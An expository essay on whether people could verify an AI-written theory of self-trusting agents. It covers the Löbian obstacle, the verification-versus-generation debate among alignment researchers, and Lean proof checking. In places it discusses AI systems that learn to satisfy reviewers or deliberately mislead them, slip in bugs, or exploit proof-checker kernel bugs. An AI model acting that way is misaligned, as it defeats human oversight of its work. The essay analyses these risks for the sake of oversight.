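# Whether humans could check an AI-produced theory of reflective reasoning

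## What a theory of reflective reasoning would contain

Reflective reasoning is an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning or that of successors it builds. People do this all the time without a theory. For example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route and leaves the individual steps to their later self, assuming that self will cope. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this example to explain that a theory should show how an agent can trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do. Their survey belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they should reason, decide and trust.

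A program that can edit its own code or design its replacement has to evaluate the new version before running it. It needs a general reason to expect the new version to make good decisions, because a program that could work out every one of those decisions in advance would hardly need the new version.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify it, the first agent does not prefer to. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time, so that they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. The same definitions cover a person deciding whether to trust an AI system, which is much of the reason people outside logic are interested in them. Nobody has a finished theory of this kind. According to the paper, tiling theorems "have a long way to go"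 before they yield significant practical advice.

The best-known difficulty comes from mathematical logic, and a deliberately simple agent is enough to show it.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that makes an observation o and then chooses an action a. It has a fallback policy, written π_fb, which assigns a default action to every observation. The default might be "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The agent also has a suggester, a clever component that its builders do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action and attaches a formal proof of this inequality:

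EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o))

Here EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, so the inequality means that the proposed action is at least as good as the default. Fallenstein and Soares call it the target theorem. The proof must be in a fixed formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. "Theory" here has the logician's sense of a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes action a if the proof is valid. If the proof is invalid or the suggester returns an error, the agent takes the default.

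This agent does at least as well as its fallback policy if everything T proves is true, a property logicians call soundness. If the agent took the default action, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Otherwise, it took an action for which T proves the inequality, so the inequality holds if T is sound. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which only rules out contradictions.

The suggester can be arbitrarily ingenious or unreliable, because its proposals take effect only with a proof, and checking a proof takes no ingenuity. People who receive a theory from an AI system would like to be in the verifier's position.

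### What the agent needs in order to approve a successor

The proposed action could be a rewrite, in which the agent replaces itself with a successor of the same design. The successor would have its own suggester, fallback policy π′_fb and formal theory T′. In this model a rewrite is an action like any other, so the old suggester must prove the target theorem for it. The proof would go like this.

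1. The value of the rewrite is the value of what the successor goes on to do. Write o′ for the next observation, P′(o′) for its probability and π′ for the successor's policy. Then EU(o, a) is the sum, over all o′, of P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)), plus a term for the case in which the boundary between agent and environment breaks down and the model no longer describes what happens.
2. The new fallback policy is good enough. If the successor always took its own default actions, the sum in step 1 would come to at least EU(o, π_fb(o)), the value of the old default.
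3. So it remains to show that the successor never does worse than its own defaults: for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).
4. The old agent can read the successor's source code. From the code it can prove that, for every o′, the successor either takes the default action or takes an action for which T′ proves the inequality in step 3.
5. If the successor takes the default, the inequality is trivial. If it takes another action, the old agent has established that T′ proves the inequality, and it has to conclude that the inequality is true.

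Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment, and step 4 is an exercise in reading code. Everything else hangs on the last move in step 5. Write □_T′ φ for the sentence "φ has a proof in T′". The old agent, reasoning in T, needs

T ⊢ □_T′ φ → φ

for every sentence φ of the relevant kind, where the symbol ⊢ means "proves". This set of axioms is the trust schema. (Fallenstein and Soares use a version in which φ contains a variable, because the inequality has to hold for all observations and actions at once.) With the schema, T proves the target theorem and the rewrite goes ahead. Without it, the agent can know that every non-default action of its successor will come with a valid proof, and still be unable to conclude that any of those actions is good.

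The natural choice is T′ = T. An agent that installs a faster suggester has no reason to also change its mathematics, and its builders trusted T by the same argument the agent is now trying to make.

### Why a theory cannot adopt the schema for itself

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can recognise, so a machine can decide whether a list of formulas is a proof. Numbers can encode formulas and proofs, so a theory of arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes T ⊢ φ from □φ, which are easy to confuse. People use T ⊢ φ to assert, from outside T, that T has a proof of φ, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that T can use as a line in a proof.

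Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, of 1931, states that a consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. With ⊥ standing for a contradiction:

if T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

Suppose T contains the trust schema for itself. One instance of the schema is □⊥ → ⊥, "if T proves a contradiction, then a contradiction is true". Since no contradiction is true, this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. So T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T would also prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement.

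One might hope to save the schema by leaving out the instance about contradictions and keeping it for ordinary claims about actions and utilities. Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls this the trivial case. The schema is useless there, because an agent that can already prove φ doesn't need to trust anyone else's proof of it.

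Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by a short argument. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, meaning that T has no proof of φ. This is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬φ, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

The result is absurd for the agent. Let φ be the inequality in step 3, taken for an arbitrary observation and action. If T has the schema for φ, then T proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, so the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy.

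That leaves the builders two options when T′ = T. They can use a theory that includes the schema for itself, but that theory will be inconsistent. Or they can stay with a theory such as ZFC, but then the argument stops at step 5 and the agent cannot use it to approve a successor, even one identical to itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. It also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is useful. There are partial workarounds, such as giving each successor a slightly weaker theory, but a careless workaround can allow an agent to put off an important task forever.

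None of this gives a person reason to doubt T. Gödel's theorem is about what a system can derive by its own rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that it leaves open whether mathematicians can establish the system's consistency by some other conclusive argument. Mathematicians can do this for many theories. Logicians call the trust schema a reflection principle, and *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) argues that anyone who accepts a mathematical theory is implicitly committed to such a principle for it. The agent's builders can adopt this principle for T, but the agent cannot do so while confined to T, and the missing theory would have to explain what it may do instead.

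Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to agents that don't rely on proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on that observation. But *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Löbian obstacle among the formal limits on self-improving AI, and gives up exact self-verification because of it.

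Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit without axioms in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They consider an automated gate that takes a current program p and a proposed replacement q and must always halt with a yes or a no. Let a program score 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise, and let p be a program that scores 0. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that there is a program q with access to its own code that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Either verdict is wrong, because q is no better than p if approved and better than p if rejected. A gate that uses randomness also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong one time in three. So a gate that never approves a bad update must reject some good ones.

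The suggester-verifier agent makes that tradeoff by design, since it rejects any proposal it cannot prove acceptable. The Löbian obstacle makes the tradeoff look poor, because the agent ends up rejecting even harmless rewrites.

### The proposal to leave the theory to AI

Very few people are working on the missing theory. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. One response is to let AI systems find the theory. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano expects a human-level reasoner to treat the design of a successor as one more decision under uncertainty, and concludes that people can probably delegate the problem to such a reasoner safely. The main reason to delegate alignment research in general, given in Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that making very capable AI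 safe may take a lot of research in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Fallenstein's reply to Christiano, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, describes how delegation might work. People build an agent that is as good as humans at mathematical philosophy. It improves itself some tens of times, with each version watching the next for deception and mistakes in reasoning. The final, much more capable agent then invents and approves the framework for all later self-improvement. Fallenstein thought the plan had a good chance of working if people could build the first agent and justifiably trust it, but doubted that they could.

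### Four layers of such a theory

An AI-produced theory of reflective reasoning would have four parts: proofs, the formal statements they establish, the definitions of agents and environments that those statements depend on, and the requirements that a trustworthy agent has to meet. Any of the four could contain an error, and each has to be checked in a different way.

The proofs have to be valid, so every step must follow from the axioms by the rules. This is the only layer where checking is mechanical, because a formal system is by definition one whose proofs a machine can recognise. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, already handle proofs of this kind. Levine reports a formalization, in the proof assistant Lean, of results in which programs use Löb's theorem to cooperate, and Moser and colleagues supply Lean versions of their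 three main theorems. Much of the human-written literature is less rigorous. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches, and the 2013 draft on the Löbian obstacle carried a warning that it might contain mathematical errors.

The formal statements have to say what their authors meant, a property known as statement fidelity. Levine imagines an AI tool that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician had in mind. Reflective reasoning is an easy place for that to happen, because "this theory is trustworthy" has several formal translations. Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, lists four:

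- the theory is consistent;
- for each sentence separately, if the theory proves it, then it holds;
- for each formula with a variable, whatever number goes in for the variable, if the theory proves the result, then it holds;
- everything the theory proves is true, where "true" is a new basic term added to the language.

For ordinary arithmetic, each of the first three is strictly weaker than the next. Suppose a paper claims to show how successors can trust one another, and contains a valid proof that their theories are consistent. The claim does not follow from the proof, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. For example, if we add to the usual axioms of arithmetic the false axiom that those axioms are inconsistent, the resulting theory is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A proof assistant would accept the paper's proof, so someone has to read the formal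 statement, unfold its definitions and notice that it is weaker than the claim made in prose.

The definitions have to fit real systems, which is the question of model adequacy. Fallenstein and Soares say that reasoning about the environment through formal logic "is not a realistic assumption". They defend it on the grounds that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that the same self-referential problems will probably appear in other frameworks. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues by comparison with chess that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game, and has no hope of building a player with limited power. That is a fair defence of studying a simple model but not a reason to rely on one. A trained neural network contains no list of axioms that anyone could label T.

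Some later models are unrealistic in other ways. One line of work let probabilistic agents represent themselves by assuming computations that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including their own. Demski says that such computation does not seem feasible in our universe, and that it skips the hard part, since trusting someone is easy when you can foresee everything they will do. Scoring successors also raises the question of whether the model matches real systems. Moser and colleagues recover a reliable gate by limiting how long it runs each candidate, then construct a chain of updates in which the time-limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. People check this layer by comparing the definitions with the systems they build, by experiment where they can.

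Last, the theory has to set the right requirements for the agent. A theorem can be valid, faithfully stated and reasonably realistic, and still show only that an agent meets an inadequate requirement. Demski and colleagues give an example from their own work. They consider an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation, and they prove in a few lines that, if only its outward behaviour affects its success, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, and so it tiles. They call the result "not very satisfying", because one calculation has fixed everything in advance and no version of the agent ever has to trust another. When they let the agent decide one observation at a time, the proof needs an assumption that the agent's separate choices are already well coordinated, which they describe as "bold and unjustifiable". They pointed out both problems themselves,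 but a reader of an AI-written theory could not count on the AI to do the same.

Researchers disagree even about whether the theory needs proofs. Yudkowsky argues that if each self-modification carries an independent chance of catastrophe, a long series of them will probably end in one, whereas proofs from true axioms add no new risk at each step. Christiano objects that the series need not be long, since ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then its abilities have overtaken the earlier design work. He also doubts that self-trust should be an axiom, since people trust their own judgement because of its track record and treat it as evidence that new considerations can overturn, much as they would treat a wise colleague's opinion. Demski has lost interest in approaches built on Löb's theorem, and would rather prove safety properties of a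 whole system than a safety condition for every action. The three disagree about what a theory should provide, not about whether any theorem is true. What a theory should provide is a conceptual question that neither a proof nor an experiment can settle, so people have to judge it by argument.

A mistake about requirements could also persist in later AI systems, after the people who made it are gone. Christiano considers the worry that a first AI system that wrongly rejects a sound pattern of reasoning will design successors that reject it too. He doubts it will, because an effective reasoner tends to pick up patterns that lead to correct predictions. Fallenstein is less reassured, because a system might fall into bad philosophy so rarely that no test detects it. It might also do so only when prompted by the thoughts of a smarter successor, at a stage when its human designers can follow the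 outline of its reasoning but little of the detail.

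## Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it

Plans to leave the theory to AI depend on people being able to check work they could not have produced. Optimists usually argue that checking an answer is, in general, easier than finding one. Computer scientists have an exact version of this claim, and people rely on a looser version whenever they buy something or hire someone.

### An exact claim and an everyday one

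Someone looking for numbers among 14, 23, 31, 38, 46, 57, 62 and 75 that add up to 150 may, with no better method, have to try many of the 256 possible selections. Checking a suggested answer of 31, 57 and 62 takes only two additions. Each extra number on the list doubles the possible selections, so a list of 100 numbers has more than 10^30 of them, while checking a suggestion never takes more than 99 additions.

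This problem belongs to a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has some evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without any evidence. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the best-known practical example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

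By definition, NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of those problems are hard to solve. This doesn't imply that an arbitrary real-world problem will have answers that are easy to check.

The everyday argument that checking an answer is easier than finding it rests on experience. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one. For example, a buyer who cares about battery life can charge two phones, play the same film on both and see which battery runs out first, which takes an evening and requires no knowledge of chemistry. Leike's counterexample is nutritional supplements, because buyers can't tell what is in a pill without expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market.

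For other tasks, checking an answer is as hard as finding it, or harder. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

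### From easy checking to delegation

The argument for delegating the theory needs several premises, which the slogan runs together:

1. People could tell a correct theory from an incorrect one by examining it.
2. Doing so takes less work than finding a correct theory.
3. It takes little enough work that the available people can finish in the time they have.
4. It stays reliable when the theory comes from an AI system that has learned to satisfy reviewers, or that is trying to mislead them.
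5. So people can leave the finding to AI systems and accept only what passes.

Checking a theory can be easier than finding it and still be hard. If people would need a thousand years to find a theory and a hundred to check it, checking would be ten times faster but still too slow for anyone who has to decide within a decade.

Leike argues that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. The main evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94 per cent of the time.

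The 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both can miss the same error. Leike concedes part of this, and says only that the claim seems true for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

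Leike has a second argument, which also appears in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and everyone else would have to find the solution independently. This seems right but incomplete, and participants in the online discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) raise two difficulties. People may be too easy to convince, as the history of philosophy and of cryptography suggests, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have checked the work successfully. Also, human authors make honest mistakes but seldom deliberately write something that only looks sound, whereas an AI might.

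In the same discussion, Leike distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the claim. In the strong version, unaided people would accept no bad alignment proposals. Rejecting some good ones would be acceptable, because an AI system can always produce more. Leike thinks this version is unlikely to be true. The weak version is that people with AI assistance, such as a second system that points out flaws, are better at evaluating proposals than AI systems are at producing them. Leike is fairly optimistic about that, with the large caveat that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. Carlsmith's survey of what could go wrong starts with evaluation problems that arise even when the AI systems are not working against anyone.

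### Christiano and Wentworth

Christiano holds that checking an answer is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented it.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) traces most of Wentworth's disagreement with Christiano to whether checking an answer is easier than finding it. Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, expects that enough research into any one household object, such as a keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, would reveal faults that are easy to overlook and well worth paying to remove. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects alignment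 work by AI systems to disappoint in the same way, because the people who commission it don't know what to pay attention to. Wentworth gives Christiano's view of checking almost no chance of being right, but still thinks that handing most alignment work to AI has a real chance of succeeding.

The household examples are consistent with the claim that checking is easier than finding, since the owner of a keyboard that slowly strains the wrists still could not have built it. But they undermine the further premise that checking is easy enough to catch every fault that matters. A person can see in a moment that a chair has a back and will bear their weight, but takes much longer to connect it with a neck that gets sore hours later. People can live with that fault in a chair, but if AI systems were going to use a theory to approve their successors, one missed fault of this kind could ruin the theory.

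Christiano and Wentworth come closest to the question of reflective reasoning when they discuss why work is easier to check in some fields than in others. Christiano places alignment research somewhere between mathematics, where recognising good work is much easier than producing it, and fields that rest on complicated judgements. Wentworth thinks that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust formulations of their main concepts, and that the purpose of agent foundations is to find such formulations for agents. Christiano replies that people can recognise a good formulation much more easily than they can devise one. If so, an AI system could supply the missing concepts as well as the theorems. The success of fields that already have their concepts doesn't settle whether he is right.

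Wentworth also argues that only a small fraction of the documents that would impress a reviewer are correct, because the correct ones have to meet an additional, complicated condition. One participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If 2^200 alignment proposals look promising and 2^100 of those are correct, a system that picks at random from the promising ones has one chance in 2^100 of picking a correct one.

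Christiano objects that the same count applies to proposals written by people, and that an argument that gives the same answer however good the reviewer is must leave out something important. Wentworth answers that human authors know how they arrived at a proposal and can partly trust that process, while a reader of an AI system's proposal has only the text. Christiano makes the stronger case about counting, since no AI system picks proposals at random and the result depends on how it picks them. But Wentworth identifies information that reviewers of an AI-written theory might lack.

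### Programs that halt

Wentworth's neatest counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops running. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that just prints the word "done", but no program can correctly determine whether every other program halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, using a self-referential construction much like the one that defeats Moser and colleagues' automated gate.

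Comparing writing a program with deciding whether it halts is a little unfair, because the writer chooses one program while the checker has to handle every possible program. Deciding whether the one-line program halts is about as easy as writing it.

Christiano replies that a checker may reject whatever they cannot judge. Someone who wants a program that halts can send back one whose behaviour is unclear and ask for another. Better still, they can require the supplier to give a number n as evidence, with the claim that the program halts within n steps. The checker can then test the claim by running the program for n steps. In NP, too, the checker receives evidence along with the answer.

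In one sense, checking a yes-or-no answer is never harder than finding it. If the finder has a method that always works, the checker can ignore the evidence and run the method again. This is little help to people checking a more capable AI system. They could neither carry out its method themselves nor confirm that it works, so they need evidence they can follow.

One drawback of insisting on such evidence is that it may be too long to check. No computable function of a program's length gives an upper limit on how long it can run before halting, so some short programs halt only after more steps than any checker could follow. The checker has to reject those programs along with the ones that never halt.

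The policy also means discarding correct work. Leike imagines an AI system that writes code relying on an "intuition" that some number is prime, but can't give evidence for it. The people in charge have to discard the code, whether the intuition is correct or the system is trying to slip in a bug. Leike calls this loss an alignment tax, and argues that automated alignment research can tolerate a large one because it isn't competing with other products in a market.

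That is less reassuring for a theory of reflective reasoning, because the discarded work might be the only correct theory available, and rejecting it would leave people with no theory at all. Every rejection also uses up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

Even a reviewer who rarely makes mistakes is likely to accept a bad theory eventually if enough are submitted. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly accepts one bad theory in a hundred, and that the errors are independent. After 100 bad submissions, the chance that at least one has been accepted is 63 per cent. A supplier who learns from each rejection would have a higher chance. Wentworth similarly argues that adversaries can look for cases that fool both the official test and the reviewer's sense of what is obvious. Repeated attempts can exploit a person's impression that a program "obviously" halts, but not a test that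 runs the program for n steps, because that test never produces a false acceptance.

### Choosing a refrigerator

Wentworth claims that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gives the example of buying a refrigerator. To put the problem in NP, Wentworth would have to write down a test that a refrigerator passes if and only if it is the best option by Wentworth's own long-term values. Even a perfect simulation of the buyer would not supply this test, because neither people's stated preferences nor their choices are identical to their long-term values. A mathematical proof from an AI system that a particular refrigerator was best would not help either, because Wentworth could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were right.

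One reader of Wentworth's post replies that the refrigerator problem isn't outside NP, because it is not yet a computational problem. Researchers believe that counting the ways to make a logical formula true is harder than anything in NP, but that task is well defined, and a slow program could do it by trying every possibility. By contrast, nobody can describe even a slow program that would choose the right refrigerator. If someone could write a formula that quickly gave each refrigerator the right score, the problem would become easy, since the buyer could score every model in the shop and take the highest.

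This correction further weakens the argument from NP to delegation. Complexity classes sort problems that someone has already stated exactly, so they provide no evidence about problems that nobody has stated. Checking may still work in those cases. People buy refrigerators they are happy with, using partial tests such as size, noise and price. But the evidence that checking is easy then has to come from experience with similar choices, and nobody has experience choosing a theory of reflective reasoning.

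Sometimes the task is clear but the information needed to check the work is missing. Wentworth describes a company in which 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that gets a single launch, which fails. The worker who built the backup yellow connector widget may never learn whether that part was at fault, because finding out would be a large project of its own. Reviewers of a theory that shapes one decisive handover to a more capable system could be in the same position.

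Developing the test can also take most of the effort. One participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort cryptographers had already spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist, and notes that they still cannot prove it secure. Christiano still thinks recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than designing one. Both can be right, but only if someone has already learned how to check, and in agent foundations much of that work remains.

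### Claims about every case

Three of the eight numbers in the earlier example add up to 150, and pointing to those three proves that the total can be reached. No selection adds up to 97, but pointing to one selection can't prove that. The direct way to check is to go through all 256 possibilities, though a careful person could skip many of them. Claims that no selection reaches a given total belong to a class called co-NP, in which a single counterexample refutes a false claim. Most researchers expect that some true claims in this class have no short proof.

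Halting works in a similar way. The evidence that a program halts is the number of steps after which it stops, whereas the claim that it never halts is about every number of steps. Christiano's example of a program to send back searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those axioms cannot prove that it does. A stronger theory can prove it, but the same question then arises about the stronger theory.

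The important claims in a theory of reflective reasoning are about every case. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent had to show that its successor would do at least as well as its defaults for every possible observation. A general theory would have to cover every successor of a given kind in every environment of a given kind, but experiments can examine only some of these. Similarly, *Computer Things*, a newsletter about software, notes that comparing two programs on a subset of inputs only tests whether they are equivalent and doesn't prove it. It also describes Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding a non-trivial property of what programs do.

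In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true assertions about a program, such as "this variable is never negative", with checking assertions that someone else has supplied. They show that finding is harder, but they also prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers both tasks, so checking has limits too.

A formal proof lets a reviewer check a claim about infinitely many cases by inspecting a finite list of formulas instead of the cases themselves. The reviewer also has to accept that if T proves the claim, then the claim is true. This is the trust schema again, which a human reviewer can adopt, unlike an agent confined to T.

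Flaws are also things that someone can point to. In Leike's talk, a second language model helps a programmer by naming a line of code and an input that makes it fail, so the programmer only has to check that case. Christiano relies on this for software security, where it is very hard to tell whether code has a hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. This is a strong reason to use AI systems as critics. However, fixing every reported flaw doesn't establish that none remain, since that is again a claim about every case. Reviewers would have to search everywhere to rule out a single flaw that someone had hidden on purpose.

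### The four layers

The claim that checking is easier than finding holds best for proofs. A program can check a fully written formal proof line by line, in time roughly proportional to the proof's length. By contrast, no algorithm can determine for every statement of arithmetic whether it has a proof of any length. If the length is limited, the question is in NP, provided "polynomial" is measured against that limit. Leike's essay gives a theorem-proving engine as an example of a fairly safe AI system that would help alignment research, since a proof checker could screen everything it produced.

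No comparable guarantee exists for the other three layers, although they fail to provide one for different reasons.

A formal statement may be short enough for an expert to read in an afternoon, even when its proof is enormous. But no program can compare the statement with what its author meant, because that meaning isn't written in a formal language. Wentworth describes the same problem with outsourced software. Formal verification tools can check code against a specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code. In the earlier example of a paper that proves consistency but claims trustworthiness, a reader who is told about the substitution can confirm it quickly. Being told that nobody has found a substitution is weaker evidence, because there may still be one.

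The claim that the definitions fit real systems applies to every system the theory is meant to cover, so one well-documented mismatch can refute it. A thousand successful trials, chosen at random from the cases of interest, would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as about three in a thousand at the 95 per cent confidence level. They would also provide little evidence about successors far more capable than any system in the trials.

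The refrigerator problem applies fully to the requirements, because there is no agreed test for what a trustworthy agent must do. Leike asks whether critics would be satisfied if an AI system wrote papers on embedded agency that the field's own researchers considered real progress. The question is reasonable, since embedded agency includes the theory of reflective reasoning. But Leike also observes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any conceptual piece is real progress, so their approval is a poor substitute for a test.

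Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do much the same for code. Researchers could likewise write down, before a theory arrives, some cases that any acceptable theory must handle. Two candidates are the agent that puts off an important task forever and the agent that tiles only because a single calculation has fixed all its choices. Such a list would catch the failures that people already understand. Extending it would take more agent foundations research, which is close to Wentworth's advice to learn more about alignment in order to get better at delegating it.

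Wei also argues that the easier a task's answers are to check, the more easily developers can train an AI system to do it. If so, AI systems will tend to become excellent at proofs before they become good at choosing definitions and requirements. An AI-produced theory could then have flawless proofs but a serious mistake in its requirements for an agent, and the quality of the proofs would give readers very little reason to trust the rest of the theory.

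## What a proof assistant can certify

A machine can check a complete formal proof, so people can accept a proof that nobody has read from a source that nobody trusts. In November 2026, people accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way in about a day. It helped that the statement was short and that mathematicians had long agreed on it. A new theory of reflective reasoning would come with new definitions, which someone would have to read.

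### How the check works

In the proof assistant Lean, statements and proofs are expressions in the same formal language. Each statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", an author writes a function that takes any such pair and reverses it. Checking the proof means confirming that the function returns a proof of B followed by a proof of A. A long proof takes many more steps to check, but they are all of this routine kind.

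A program called the kernel checks the proof. Authors rarely write proofs in the detail the kernel needs, so they use search programs and, increasingly, AI systems to fill in the steps. These tools may be large and full of bugs, but Naskręcki (2026) explains in *Introduction to Lean* that Lean's design requires only the small kernel to be correct. Fallenstein and Soares's agent divides the work in the same way between its ingenious suggester and its simple verifier.

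A proof can also use axioms, which are statements that an author assumes without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and Lean's *Axioms* warns that adding a false one undermines every proof that depends on it. Lean records which axioms each proof uses and lists them on request. The list also shows whether a proof has gaps, because an author who leaves out part of a proof has to write "sorry" in its place, and Lean counts "sorry" as an axiom. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) suggested that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

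The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar discovered one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, even a contradiction. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an independently written checker called nanoda didn't have this bug. But nanoda had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Developers have fixed both bugs, but the case shows that a second checker protects better against accidental errors than against someone who studies both programs.

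A stronger protection is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building one, called con-leche, after AI models had become very good at finding kernel bugs. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. Con-leche's correctness proof assumes set theory, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

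The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file, the challenge. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where harmful code cannot reach the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. It then runs the kernel on the exported proof and checks that the theorem proved matches the one in the challenge. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox and comparator itself. The user must also trust that the person who wrote the challenge made no mistake, an assumption that no further software can remove.

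### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of mathematics, which human experts review. The communities worked through four questions from a blog post of the week before, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

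1. Does the Lean statement match the ordinary one? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
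4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers, including con-leche.

Checking the proof took little computing for its size. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a shorter, rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

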